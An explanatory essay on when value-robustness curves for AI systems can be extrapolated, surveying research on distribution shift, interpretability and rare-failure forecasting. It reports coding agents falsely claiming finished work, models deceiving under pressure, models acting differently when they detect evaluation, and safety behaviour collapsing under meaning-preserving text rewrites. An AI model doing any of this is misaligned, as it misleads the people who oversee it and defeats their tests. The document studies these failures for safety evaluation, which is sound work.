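# What mechanistic understanding would justify extrapolating value-robustness curves in AI

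## What a value-robustness curve shows and what projecting it assumes

A value-robustness curve is a graph of how often an AI system keeps to its intended values as its situation moves away from the ones its developers trained it on. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Many also now work as agents, running commands, editing files and sending messages over long stretches without a person checking each step. Developers train these models towards values such as honesty, then test how well the training worked. But some of the situations that matter most are very different from the tested ones, including tasks so far beyond human ability that nobody could set them up or judge what the system had done. Predicting behaviour in those situations requires extending the curve past its last measured point. The curve's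 smoothness is a weak reason for doing so, and knowledge of what goes on inside the model might provide a better one.

### The curve

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations developers used to train or test a system and those it now faces. Situations like the training ones are in-distribution, and those that differ from them in some stated respect are out-of-distribution. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes networks that learned to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays but did worse on images from other hospitals, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Plaut treats alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, as largely a problem of distribution shift too. A system that acts well under supervision is aligned at least in those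 situations, but its good behaviour may not carry over to others.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) adopts the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action. It measures a model's values in scenarios with exactly two actions, where two values conflict over which to choose. Another language model then scores how far the choice served a given value. This makes values testable without having to settle whether the model "really" holds them.

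Value robustness is then the share of cases in which a system acts on its intended values when its situation differs from training. To plot it, an evaluator collects situations x at each size of shift s, lets the model M act, and has a judge give the action M(x) a mark v, which is 1 if the action accords with the intended value and 0 if it does not:

R(s) = the average of v(x, M(x)) over the situations x at shift s.

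The tested range runs from s = 0, where situations resemble training, to the largest shift at which anyone has measured behaviour. The target situations are the novel superhuman ones that someone wants to project the curve to. They lie beyond the tested range and may also differ from the tested cases in ways that s does not capture.

As an invented example of honesty towards users, suppose a coding assistant reports truthfully on its own work in 98% of ten-minute tasks, 96% of tasks ten times as long, and 94% of tasks a hundred times as long, which is about two working days. The longer tasks are also less familiar, because training contained fewer of them. The rate falls by two percentage points with each tenfold increase in task length, so extending the trend gives 90% for tasks that would take a person a working year. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the assistant was honest in the first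 place.

In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent working on a dropdown menu reported that "All changes are in place" while other controls on the same page still took typed text. Such a false report isn't necessarily a lie, because honesty concerns whether a model states what it believes. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that evaluators can measure honesty separately from accuracy, so whoever draws the curve has to decide which one to plot. The judge also needs something to check the reports against. Each of the 100 tasks in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) contains a step that fails in a known way, such as a missing attachment or a denied permission. Each task also specifies the evidence required to show completion, so any unsupported claim of success is easy to spot.

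Measured curves are harder to project than the invented one. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) made customer-service agents end each message with a tag naming the stage their task had reached, then compared the tags with the true state of the simulated environment. Tags from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct at more than 90% of checkpoints before the agents had acted, at 6–12% mid-task, and at 87–89% once the task was complete. An evaluator who had seen only the drop would have predicted that the tags would stay mostly wrong.

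Behaviour can also improve as pressure rises. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put models through 14 linked consulting tasks, inserted stressful events, and had a separate model check the record for deception. GPT-4o's deception rate rose from low to high pressure, then dropped at the level labelled critical, where the model tended to respond to the event with a statement about being honest and reliable. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), agents stated the limits of their own abilities in 2 of 120 assessments under light challenge and 62 of 120 under heavy challenge. Task stage, pressure and accumulated difficulty are different axes, and a wrong stage tag may come from confusion, so the three results don't belong on one curve, but they do show that R(s) can't be presumed to decline smoothly.

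### Why nobody can simply test further out

Each new test at a larger shift widens the tested range, so more measurement helps up to a point. In the target situations, though, some of what we need to measure R(s) becomes unavailable.

The situations x are one of them. Plaut argues that no training or testing programme can cover everything a general-purpose system will meet, partly because the world keeps changing and produces situations that were not possible during development. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If there is now a vase on that surface, the robot's training data fit equally well with breaking it being good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training set would still leave something else out.

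The judge v is another. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that humans may be unable to supervise or evaluate a system far more capable than themselves, and without a trustworthy judge we can't measure the curve's height. A mistake in the target situations might also leave no opportunity to correct it, so testing the system there is a poor way to learn.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Applied to Anthropic's Claude models, the tool found signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour during coding, though the model never mentioned any suspicion. It found such signs on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.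 The tool sometimes invents details, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is wide. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the evaluator has measured R(s) only under test conditions. In September 2026, according to the AI publication Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research held that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed so much evaluation awareness that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

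### Looking inside a neural network

A language model is a neural network that cuts text into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer mixes information between the pieces, multiplies and adds the numbers using fixed quantities called weights, and passes the new lists to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The activations at layer l are a(l) = f(a(l−1)), where f is that layer's fixed function. The numbers from the last layer give a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program picks one, appends it and starts again. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the output scores well. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, and nobody can work it out directly by reading the weights.

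An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something, such as the state of Texas. Researchers can observe representations, for example by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. They can also intervene by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activates a representation of Texas and answers "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas representation for a California one, the answer became "Sacramento", so the model was using that intermediate step. In an interchange intervention, the replacement activations come from running the same model on a different input.

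Observation alone can mislead. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), models had to infer a task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task from the activations at a single position with 100% accuracy, yet replacing those activations transferred the task in 0% of cases. Changing the output required coordinated changes at nearly all the example positions.

A causal variable is an internal quantity whose value, when changed, changes the output in the way an explanation predicts. A mechanism is the set of internal parts, with their causal relations, that together produce a behaviour. Even a successful intervention does not establish a mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If activations h predict refusal y, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y),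 a researcher can claim that refusal is readable at that layer. If setting the activations to a chosen value changes the refusal rate, written p(y | do(h := h′)), the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may also produce refusal, or that the effect will persist under new kinds of attack. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed.

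Anthropic's study also describes a small mechanism related to honesty. Claude has a default circuit (a group of connected internal parts) that makes it respond that it lacks the information to answer. A representation of "known entity" switches this default off, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines when the name is the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" representation, the model answered, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same failure sometimes occurs without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other facts about the person.

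### Two projections

Two kinds of projection are easily confused. A same-model projection predicts how a trained model will behave on new inputs. Its weights stay fixed, and only the activations change. A successor projection predicts how a later, more capable model will behave on new inputs. The weights differ too, so what researchers learned about the old model's mechanism may not apply to the new one.

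Wang and colleagues give a reason for caution about projecting a curve from one model to its successor. After they removed formatting that their strict scoring rejected, GPT-6 Astra named the stage correctly at every mid-task checkpoint, where GPT-5.5 had nearly always failed. But after completion, where GPT-5.5 did well, Astra was right at only 48.1% of checkpoints, usually reporting that work remained. They warn that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of model generation. Still, a forecast of Astra's accuracy based on GPT-5.5's curve would have been right for checkpoints before the model acted, far too low mid-task and far too high after completion.

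There is also some evidence of continuity. Liu and colleagues computed how similar 66 values were to one another inside four base models from two families, and the patterns agreed closely across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Some of the arrangement of values therefore seems to recur. However, the models had only 7 to 32 billion weights, and a shared arrangement does not establish a shared mechanism for acting on those values under pressure.

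### What any projection assumes

Both projections assume that whatever produced the curve in the tested range continues to produce it outside that range. For the same model, this means that the parts that drove good behaviour on familiar inputs still drive it on unfamiliar ones, through the same causal relations. For a successor model, it also means that training has again produced an equivalent mechanism.

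Good scores do not show that the assumption holds. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that many solutions usually fit the training data. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways and behave differently on other data. A well-known example is goal misgeneralisation, in which a network competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The R(s) curves of two such networks would match up to some shift and then diverge.

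Drawing on Bayesian learning theory, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that even a perfect specification might not be enough. Suppose the intended solution fits the data better than a shortcut by an amount a per example, but is more complex by an amount b, on a technical measure of complexity. Learning then favours the shortcut until there are enough examples, specifically for as long as n / log n is smaller than b / a, where n is the number of examples. The theorem describes an idealised learner, which actual training methods only resemble. Simplicity can also help generalisation. In an experiment they cite on small networks, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised its data.

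Some researchers would answer that this theory is unnecessary, since machine learning reached its present state with almost none. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept the history but reply that other technologies could no longer rely on trial and error when they had to operate far outside normal conditions. Their argument is strong for the target situations but much weaker for a modest step past the tested range, where test results may be enough evidence.

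Three kinds of evidence bear on the assumption. The first is internal representations, which can show which variables the behaviour depends on and sometimes predict what surface descriptions miss. Liu and colleagues trained models on single values and measured how adherence to other values changed. Similarity between the values' internal representations correlated with those changes at 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarity between their written descriptions. The maximum for any predictor of that type was about 0.89. The internal representations therefore carry real information about the changes, but far too little to forecast them reliably. The study also measured how training on one value affects others, not how behaviour changes as shifts grow.

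Causes of failure matter because an average score does not show them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Claude's misfire on half-familiar names is a failure mode, meaning a distinct cause of breakdown in valued behaviour, and its effect on the curve depends on how often such names appear. If they are rare in the tests and common in the target situations, R(s) could fall sharply even if the mechanism stays the same.

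A causal relation is invariant if it stays the same when the situation changes. Invariance is the most direct evidence on the assumption, but it is easy to claim too soon. Joshi and colleagues list edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on data unlike their training set. For the coding assistant, a researcher would have to find the variable that makes it admit a failed step in a ten-minute task, show by intervention that the same variable has the same effect in a two-day task, and then give some reason to expect that effect in a year-long task.

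## Measuring the curve

Evaluators have to measure a value-robustness curve before anyone can look for the mechanism behind it. The definition of R(s) leaves open which behaviour to score as v, how to measure the shift s, and which situations to average over. If two evaluators make these choices differently, one could find a gradual decline and the other a sudden drop when testing the same model.

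### Which value to score

Intended values tend to coincide with surface features. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare assistant whose user keeps picking doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. The assistant may have learned that the user wants to understand the options and decide, or only that the user picks family doctors. As long as the two coincide, an assistant that learned the value and one that learned the specialty will get the same score on every test.

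In the benchmark, a language model reads between 5 and 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI tools. The user always chooses the tool that pairs one value with one surface feature (say, avoiding harm with formal language) over the tool with another pair (justice with informal language). The test question swaps the features, so avoiding harm now comes with informal language, and the model has to predict the user's choice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. Guessing would give 0.5.

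Across about 105,000 answers, nine models scored 0.30 on average, and all scored below 0.5. Giving the models forty examples helped no more than giving them five. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones, and explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Scores varied more by value, reaching 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options embodied, the models did well, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value from the choices.

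This is a deliberately harsh test, because the value and the feature coincide perfectly in the examples and a cautious reader might reasonably bet on either. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and learned only from examples in the prompt. They were also predicting someone else's choices, which is different from acting on values of their own. The 0.30 is therefore not a measurement of value robustness. The design matters more here, because it exposes one way in which a curve can look smooth for the wrong reason. Suppose the value and the surface feature come apart in a fraction q(s) of the situations at shift s. Suppose also that the model always acts well when they coincide, and acts on the value in a fraction d of the cases when they don't. Then

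R(s) = 1 − q(s) × (1 − d).

With d = 0.30, R is 96.5% when 5% of the situations separate the two, 93% when 10% do, and 30% when all of them do. The small drop from 96.5% to 93% results from the evaluator's choice of situations, so it doesn't show that the model is robust. Tests that never separated the two would produce a flat line at 100%.

Evaluators could also measure a model's priorities among values once and predict its behaviour from those. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values and compared the answers of twelve models. A researcher who signs as Tim on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, used 43,960 questions from that project to rank 3,302 values for each of several models. The ranking gives each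 value a strength θ, and the probability that value A wins over value B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB)),

apart from a correction for questions whose wording favours one side. For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" beats "narrative restraint" by 1.73, which gives it an 85% chance of winning. For xAI's Grok-4 the gap is 7.10 and the chance is 99.9%.

On comparisons not used for fitting, the rankings predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, where chance is 50%. These comparisons came from the same collection as the fitted ones, so they involve almost no shift. In a small trial with 20 pairs of values and longer conversations, the rankings still did better than chance. They were little help with refusals, since rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values generally didn't change whether it refused. Tim calls the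 work an interim note, and the samples are small.

The format of the question also affects the results. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) put the same 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations in three ways, asking for a rating of each response by itself, a choice between two responses, and a free answer. Of the 17 configurations with enough usable data, ratings reliably predicted choices in 10. The typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The order of ten broad values agreed fairly well between ratings and choices (a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order) and less well between ratings and free answers (0.43). The 0.43 figure is uncertain because the software used to identify values in text failed the study's own standard for coverage. Swapping the order of the two options changed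 the choices in all 18 configurations that could be tested.

In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, chose a different response in all eight paired comparisons, and then wrote a free-form answer about legal options and safety. An average of these three results would not accurately describe any of them.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found that three common ways of inferring values from a model's answers all gave noticeably different results after changes in format that didn't affect the meaning. The measured values also correlated only weakly with the actions the models preferred. However, *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) infers priorities among 16 values from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and finds that these priorities predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a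 separate test. Measured values seem to predict behaviour best when they are inferred from choices that resemble it.

For a value-robustness curve, v should measure what the model does, and the format should stay the same along the whole curve. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work in which models' priorities changed between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. If an evaluator used multiple choice for the easy situations and free action for the hard ones, the effect of changing the format would look like an effect of the shift. The judge also has to stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

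### How to measure the shift

Before 2023, most benchmarks for distribution shift tested each kind of shift at a single, roughly fixed strength. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* that two quite different curves can pass through the same pair of scores, one without shift and one with it. They trained small networks on clean and slightly noisy images of handwritten digits and tested them at ten levels of noise. Networks trained in the standard way, and selected for doing best at level 4, got 77.8% right at that level, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6, though the noise grew by the same amount at each step.

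They also compared two networks that were both highly accurate on clean digits. One seemed to rely on local details and the other more on overall shape. Noise ruins local details quickly, so the first network did well until those details stopped being informative. These are small image classifiers and their accuracy isn't a value, but for values too, a score at one level of shift can be a poor guide even to the score at the next level.

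Noise comes in levels, but distribution shift in language has no obvious measure. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tried several in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models and built 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different periods, groups of users or places. The groups differed in how early people had started using the service and how heavily they used it. In each setting, they compared a small language model trained on the mismatched prompts with an otherwise identical model trained on prompts from the target period, group or place. GPT-4o judged which model answered better, and the loss rate is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost.

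The table below includes two of their measures of shift. MAUVE estimates how much two collections of text overlap, from 0 (hardly at all) to 1 (almost completely). The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no shift and lower values mean more shift.

| Axis of shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | Loss rate | Win rate |
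|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% |
| Random samples (no real shift) | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – |

Loss rises with measured distance within an axis, at least roughly, but not from one axis to another. As the gap in time between training and test prompts grew, so did both the measured shift and the losses. Different user groups wrote the most similar prompts by both measures, yet the loss rate across groups was about twice that for time. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but a model trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its contests on the Californian ones.

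The design may explain part of the gap. On the time axis, the better-matched twin also trained on all the earlier months, so the two models shared more training data than the pairs on the other axes did. The loss rate also compares a model's answer quality with its twin's, so it can't be converted into the share of cases in which a model kept to a value. Even so, plotting all 192 settings on one graph with MAUVE as s would give a curve whose shape depended on how many settings came from each axis.

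The measure of shift, s, can also track the wrong thing. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) altered the value-laden sentences of medical cases in steps, first rewording 20% of the words, eventually rewording all of them, and finally reversing the values at stake. The models' decisions held up under rewording and changed when the values did. If s counted changed words, a complete rewording would count as an enormous shift, and the flat curve would look reassuring even though the values had stayed the same. Reversing a value could take only a few words but may change the right decision, in which case a model that stuck to its earlier answer would be consistent but not value-robust.

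Some differences escape the ruler altogether. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into a part that a model's representation of the text captures and a part that it doesn't. The second part includes facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, as well as details that a human reader would notice but the representation loses. A common way to estimate performance on a new population is to give extra weight to those tested cases that resemble it. That corrects only for the captured part. Lin and colleagues show that the true error could be as high as

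adjusted error + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

Here σ is how badly the captured features predict the model's errors, and ν grows with the amount of reweighting needed. An evaluator can estimate both from the data. C_Y is how much of the remaining error the missing variables would explain, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how closely those two effects go together. Nobody can compute these three without the missing variables, so an evaluator has to assume plausible values. One way to choose them is to hide some known features and measure how much difference that makes.

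They tried this reweighting with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics. One set of altered problems had surface changes such as new numbers, and another had changes to the underlying logic. The reweighted estimate was too optimistic for both sets, and more so when the logic had changed. Several older and simpler text models showed almost complete overlap between the original problems and those with altered logic. An evaluator who used one of these models to measure s would place the altered problems near s = 0 and then find an unexplained drop there. The bound also assumes that every target text had some chance of appearing among the tested texts. Novel superhuman situations may well break that assumption, and reweighting the tested cases could not then predict behavior in them.

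### Why capability is no substitute

Capability is usually easier to score than values, because a sum or a science question has a right answer. A capability curve, which plots correct answers against shift, could therefore be a useful proxy for a value curve if the two moved together. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, by rewriting text with rules that preserve its meaning but make it look unlike ordinary language.

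The study covered eight models, four with downloadable weights and four commercial. Once the models could work with the rewritten text, each faced the same kinds of question in original and rewritten text. The questions came from three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and from a set of harmful requests. Each test had 100 items. If skills and values carried over equally well, both sets of scores should have stayed about the same.

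GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful responses rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Its task scores changed much less, going from 62.7% to 53.0% on general knowledge, from 89% to 90% on science, and from 83% to 88% on mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash's harmful responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while it lost at most 7.3 percentage points on any task. Claude 4 Sonnet's harmful responses rose from 0% to 12%. It kept high scores on two tasks but had a larger drop on the third, which Li and colleagues attribute to a more reserved style of answering. These are older models, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

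Adapting GPT-4.1 mini to the rewritten text had already raised its harmful responses to ordinary requests from 0% to 13.3%, so its baseline is higher than that of the model OpenAI released. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 75% to 4.7% in mathematics, so models sometimes lose skills too. Mistral-7B responded harmfully about 80% of the time in both forms, which left little room for a rise. But the pattern recurred with other behaviours. After the rewriting, GPT-4.1 mini sided with a user's mistaken opinion in 70.3% of cases, up from 56%, and gave stereotyped answers in 28.7%, up from 7.3%. The size of the change depends on the value, which is another reason not to merge several values into one curve.

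Low capability can also make a model's values look more robust than they are. In further tests on Llama 3 8B, Li, Sovrano and colleagues corrupted the rewritten text increasingly heavily in three ways. In two of these, task scores fell to almost nothing and harmful responses fell to under 1%. A curve that counted only harmful responses would have made the model look safer, when it could no longer understand the request. In the third, 36% of responses were still harmful after task scores had collapsed. Evaluators therefore need to show capability beside value robustness at every shift. Where capability is near zero, the absence of harm is very weak evidence of good values, and a more capable successor might understand the requests that its predecessor couldn't.

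### What to average over

R(s) is an average, so its value depends on the mix of situations. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about language models that stand in for survey respondents, notes that the largest groups dominate such an average. The average can match the true figure for a population while being wrong for every group within it, if the errors cancel out.

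A clear trend across models can also hide a large group of cases in which the trend reverses. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that misleading correlations are rare. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found coherent subsets of the shifted data on which models did worse the better they did on familiar data. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the shifted test set. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives an example from chest X-rays, where some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of the patients at another, despite a high average there. Salaudeen and colleagues used an algorithm designed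 to find such subsets, so their result doesn't show how models would perform on an ordinary subgroup.

The coding assistant from the previous section, whose honesty fell in a neat line, can illustrate this for a single model. Suppose that in 10% of its tasks a step fails in a way the user is unlikely to notice, and that the other 90% are routine:

| Task length | Routine tasks (90%) | Tasks with a hidden failure (10%) | All tasks |
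|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Ten times as long | 99% | 69% | 96% |
| A hundred times as long | 99% | 49% | 94% |

The overall line is the same as before, but it now combines one group of tasks in which honesty stays constant and another in which it drops sharply. If both trends continued to tasks that take a working year, the assistant would be honest in 99% of routine tasks and 9% of those with a hidden failure. The overall rate would be 90%, matching the simple projection, but only if hidden failures still occurred in a tenth of the tasks. If they occurred in half, it would be 54%. Long tasks have more steps that can fail, so the share with hidden failures is likely to change.

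An evaluator who is free to choose subgroups after the test could find a bad one for almost any model, or leave one out without saying so. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends defining subgroups before the test, based on the decision that depends on the result. For the assistant, that would mean separating tasks by whether a step failed and whether the user could tell, because those factors determine when honesty has a downside.

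### What a usable curve reports

Judging a projection requires several curves, one for each axis of shift, each labelled with the measure it uses. For the assistant, the axes might be the length of the task, the unfamiliarity of the software and the pressure to finish. Some tests should also vary two axes at once, because separate results for length and pressure can't show what happens in a long task under heavy pressure. Seegmiller and Preum did not study combinations such as particular user groups over time. Each curve also needs the matching capability scores and a separate plot for each subgroup.

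Each point also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. With 100 tasks at each length, the usual 95% intervals around the assistant's three rates run from about 93% to 99%, 90% to 98%, and 88% to 97%. Those data would fit a flat line or a much steeper fall about as well as a decline of two points per step. Intervals for subgroups are wider. If only 10 of the 100 longest tasks contained a hidden failure and the assistant was honest in 5 of them, the interval would run from 24% to 76%. These intervals cover only sampling error. Disagreement between judges, the effect of the question's format, and any recognition by the model that it is being tested add further uncertainty, which more tasks of the same kind won't reduce.

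Finally, the report should give the largest shift tested on every axis and for every subgroup, because the average can cover a much wider range than some of its parts. For example, an assistant's curve might extend to two-day tasks even though no task longer than an hour contained a hidden failure. Its honesty about hidden failures would then have been tested only on tasks of up to an hour.

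## How far test results alone can carry a projection

The simplest way to project a value-robustness curve is to fit a line to the measured points and extend it, without looking inside the model. Statisticians have good methods for one version of this task, predicting rare failures across a huge number of situations from tests on a small number. These methods work when the new situations are of the same kind as the tested ones. If they differ in kind, test results constrain predictions much less, and in simple cases we can calculate how much less.

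### Forecasting rare failures

A failure that occurs in one response per million will almost never appear in a test of a thousand responses, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion. Evaluators usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send the most popular models billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one.

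A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability p as the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has produced only refusals might still have a p of 1 in 10,000. Measuring p shows how likely the model was to fail, even in a test with no failures.

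They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern called Gumbel, in which the score that only one prompt in n exceeds rises in a straight line with log n:

ψ(n) = A + B × log n.

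They estimate A and B from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. −log p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line in ψ stays straight, −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast p is then 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

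In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers measured the probability that several Claude models would give one particular harmful answer to each prompt. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A minority of very large misses raised that average, since 72% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The typical error shrank from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the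 Gumbel method.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues relates more closely to values. Developers often give a model standing instructions about its role, such as acting as a health assistant, and some instructions might make it more inclined to seek power or resist being shut down. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of such instructions and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasting matters most when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, and in those cases the average error was 14 points. They caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions might not match what a model does in open-ended work.

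Measuring p is expensive if any harmful answer counts, because a rare answer takes thousands of samples to find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost by making a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They added a fixed pattern to its activations so that harmful answers became common, sampled from this version, and corrected for the change:

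estimated p = the average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and Q(x) is the unsafe version's. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It changes activations only to make failures more frequent and doesn't explain them.

Their results also show how much testing only one answer per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

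### What these forecasts rely on

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they say that they studied changes only in the number of prompts. On the value-robustness curve, they hold the shift s fixed and increase the number of situations at that s. This describes one point on the curve in more detail, including failures too rare to affect the average R(s), but it doesn't extend the curve to larger shifts.

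Rewording a prompt can change p greatly even when the meaning barely changes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a p of about one in a million, while the worst of its 25 rewordings had a p of 19%. Anyone who had measured only the original would have underestimated p for that rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

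Test results could still forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings. Measurements of p for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings accurately predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given risk. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The unseen prompts were therefore new wordings of familiar requests, written by the same model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method to agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case. During training, a random split divides each set of tasks into a small part for making the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment. Agents trained this way may become easier to forecast on more tasks of the same kind, but a random split can't show whether the forecast would hold if the tasks changed.

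The other assumption is that the tail keeps its shape. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 triggers a completely different failure. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably include no such prompt, and the ten highest scores would then not reflect that failure. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the method to work at larger scales too, where checking it would take millions or billions of prompts.

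Developers can make the same-distribution assumption more realistic by testing on prompts from real use. OpenAI simulates deployment with such prompts to estimate how common various behaviours will be, although *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation is less precise for very rare events. Extreme-value methods could help with those events. However, nobody has a sample of real use from the target situations.

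### Equal scores, different computations

A forecast for more prompts of the kind already tested doesn't depend on how the model works inside. If two models respond to such prompts with the same probabilities, the same forecast is right for both. Their internal differences matter once the situations differ from those tested.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that equally successful networks can work in essentially different ways. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers choose the ingredients and conditions and can predict the yield. AI developers can similarly predict how well a model will score on its training objective, but they can't predict its other properties or tell from the score which algorithm the network has learned.

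*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models using measures of their internal activity, such as how compact or spread out their representations are. Models with nearly identical scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or following instructions often had very different internal profiles. This makes it plausible that the models compute their answers differently, but it doesn't prove that they would behave differently in new situations, since two programs can store information differently and still always give the same output.

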